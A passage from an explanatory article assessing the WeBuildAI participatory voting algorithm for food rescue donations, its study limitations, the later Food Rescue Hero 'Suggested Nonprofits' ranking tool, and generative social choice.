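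These reactions come from a small group of volunteers who had spent hours with the researchers, and eight of the original 23 dropped out before the final interviews. One participant considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. The study had no comparison group that used the same system without helping to design it. Nearly all the participants were white, and the food recipients, who had the most at stake, gave no opinion.

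Lee and colleagues think it would be very hard for participants to manipulate the system, because each model votes on many decisions that nobody can foresee. This is convincing for individual donations, but a food pantry can still benefit from always favouring organisations of its own size or in neighbourhoods like its own. The researchers acknowledge that the risk needs testing in practice.

### What became of the system

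In 2019, Lee and colleagues described a field deployment as their next step. *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026), a university lecture by one of the system's designers, presents the test on historical data, the interface and the participants' comments, but no results from the field. This suggests that the voting system did not go into regular use, although a lecture isn't a complete record.

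The charity now uses a related tool. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes Suggested Nonprofits, a feature of the software that 412 Food Rescue and similar organisations use. It traces the feature to research with Jonathan Lynn and Min Kyung Lee, first author of *WeBuildAI*. The software removes recipients that are closed or can't accept the food, then ranks the rest, placing them higher if they are close to the donor or haven't had a donation for a while. The description doesn't mention individual models, votes or group weights.

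The tool also leaves out some factors the participants cared about. The developers considered using local data on food insecurity but decided against it for now, because the data don't cover all the areas where their partners work. A neighbourhood's needs, which the earlier models measured by poverty, income and access to food, therefore don't directly affect the ranking.

According to Food Rescue Hero, Suggested Nonprofits became widely available in 2024, and organisations that had received few donations soon began to get more. Ridge, who works for Food Rescue Hero, reports in *People Over Algorithms* that rescues have since doubled at the quarter of sites that had the fewest, but doesn't compare them with similar sites that didn't use the tool. If the figure is right, a simple ranking can also help neglected recipients, so the more even distribution in the 2018 simulation is weak evidence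 for voting in particular.

Other researchers have continued to let learned models of individuals vote. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, for example, uses jury models to choose among AI systems' answers in a small experiment. Procaccia's lecture moves on to generative social choice, which deals with options that nobody has written down yet. It uses participants' survey responses to predict how satisfied each would be with a given statement. A second step looks for a new statement that makes the r-th most satisfied member of a group as satisfied as possible. With r = 50 in a group of 100, for instance, it tries to maximize the level of satisfaction that at least 50 people reach. This step requires satisfaction levels that can be compared between people, whereas Borda count needs only rankings.
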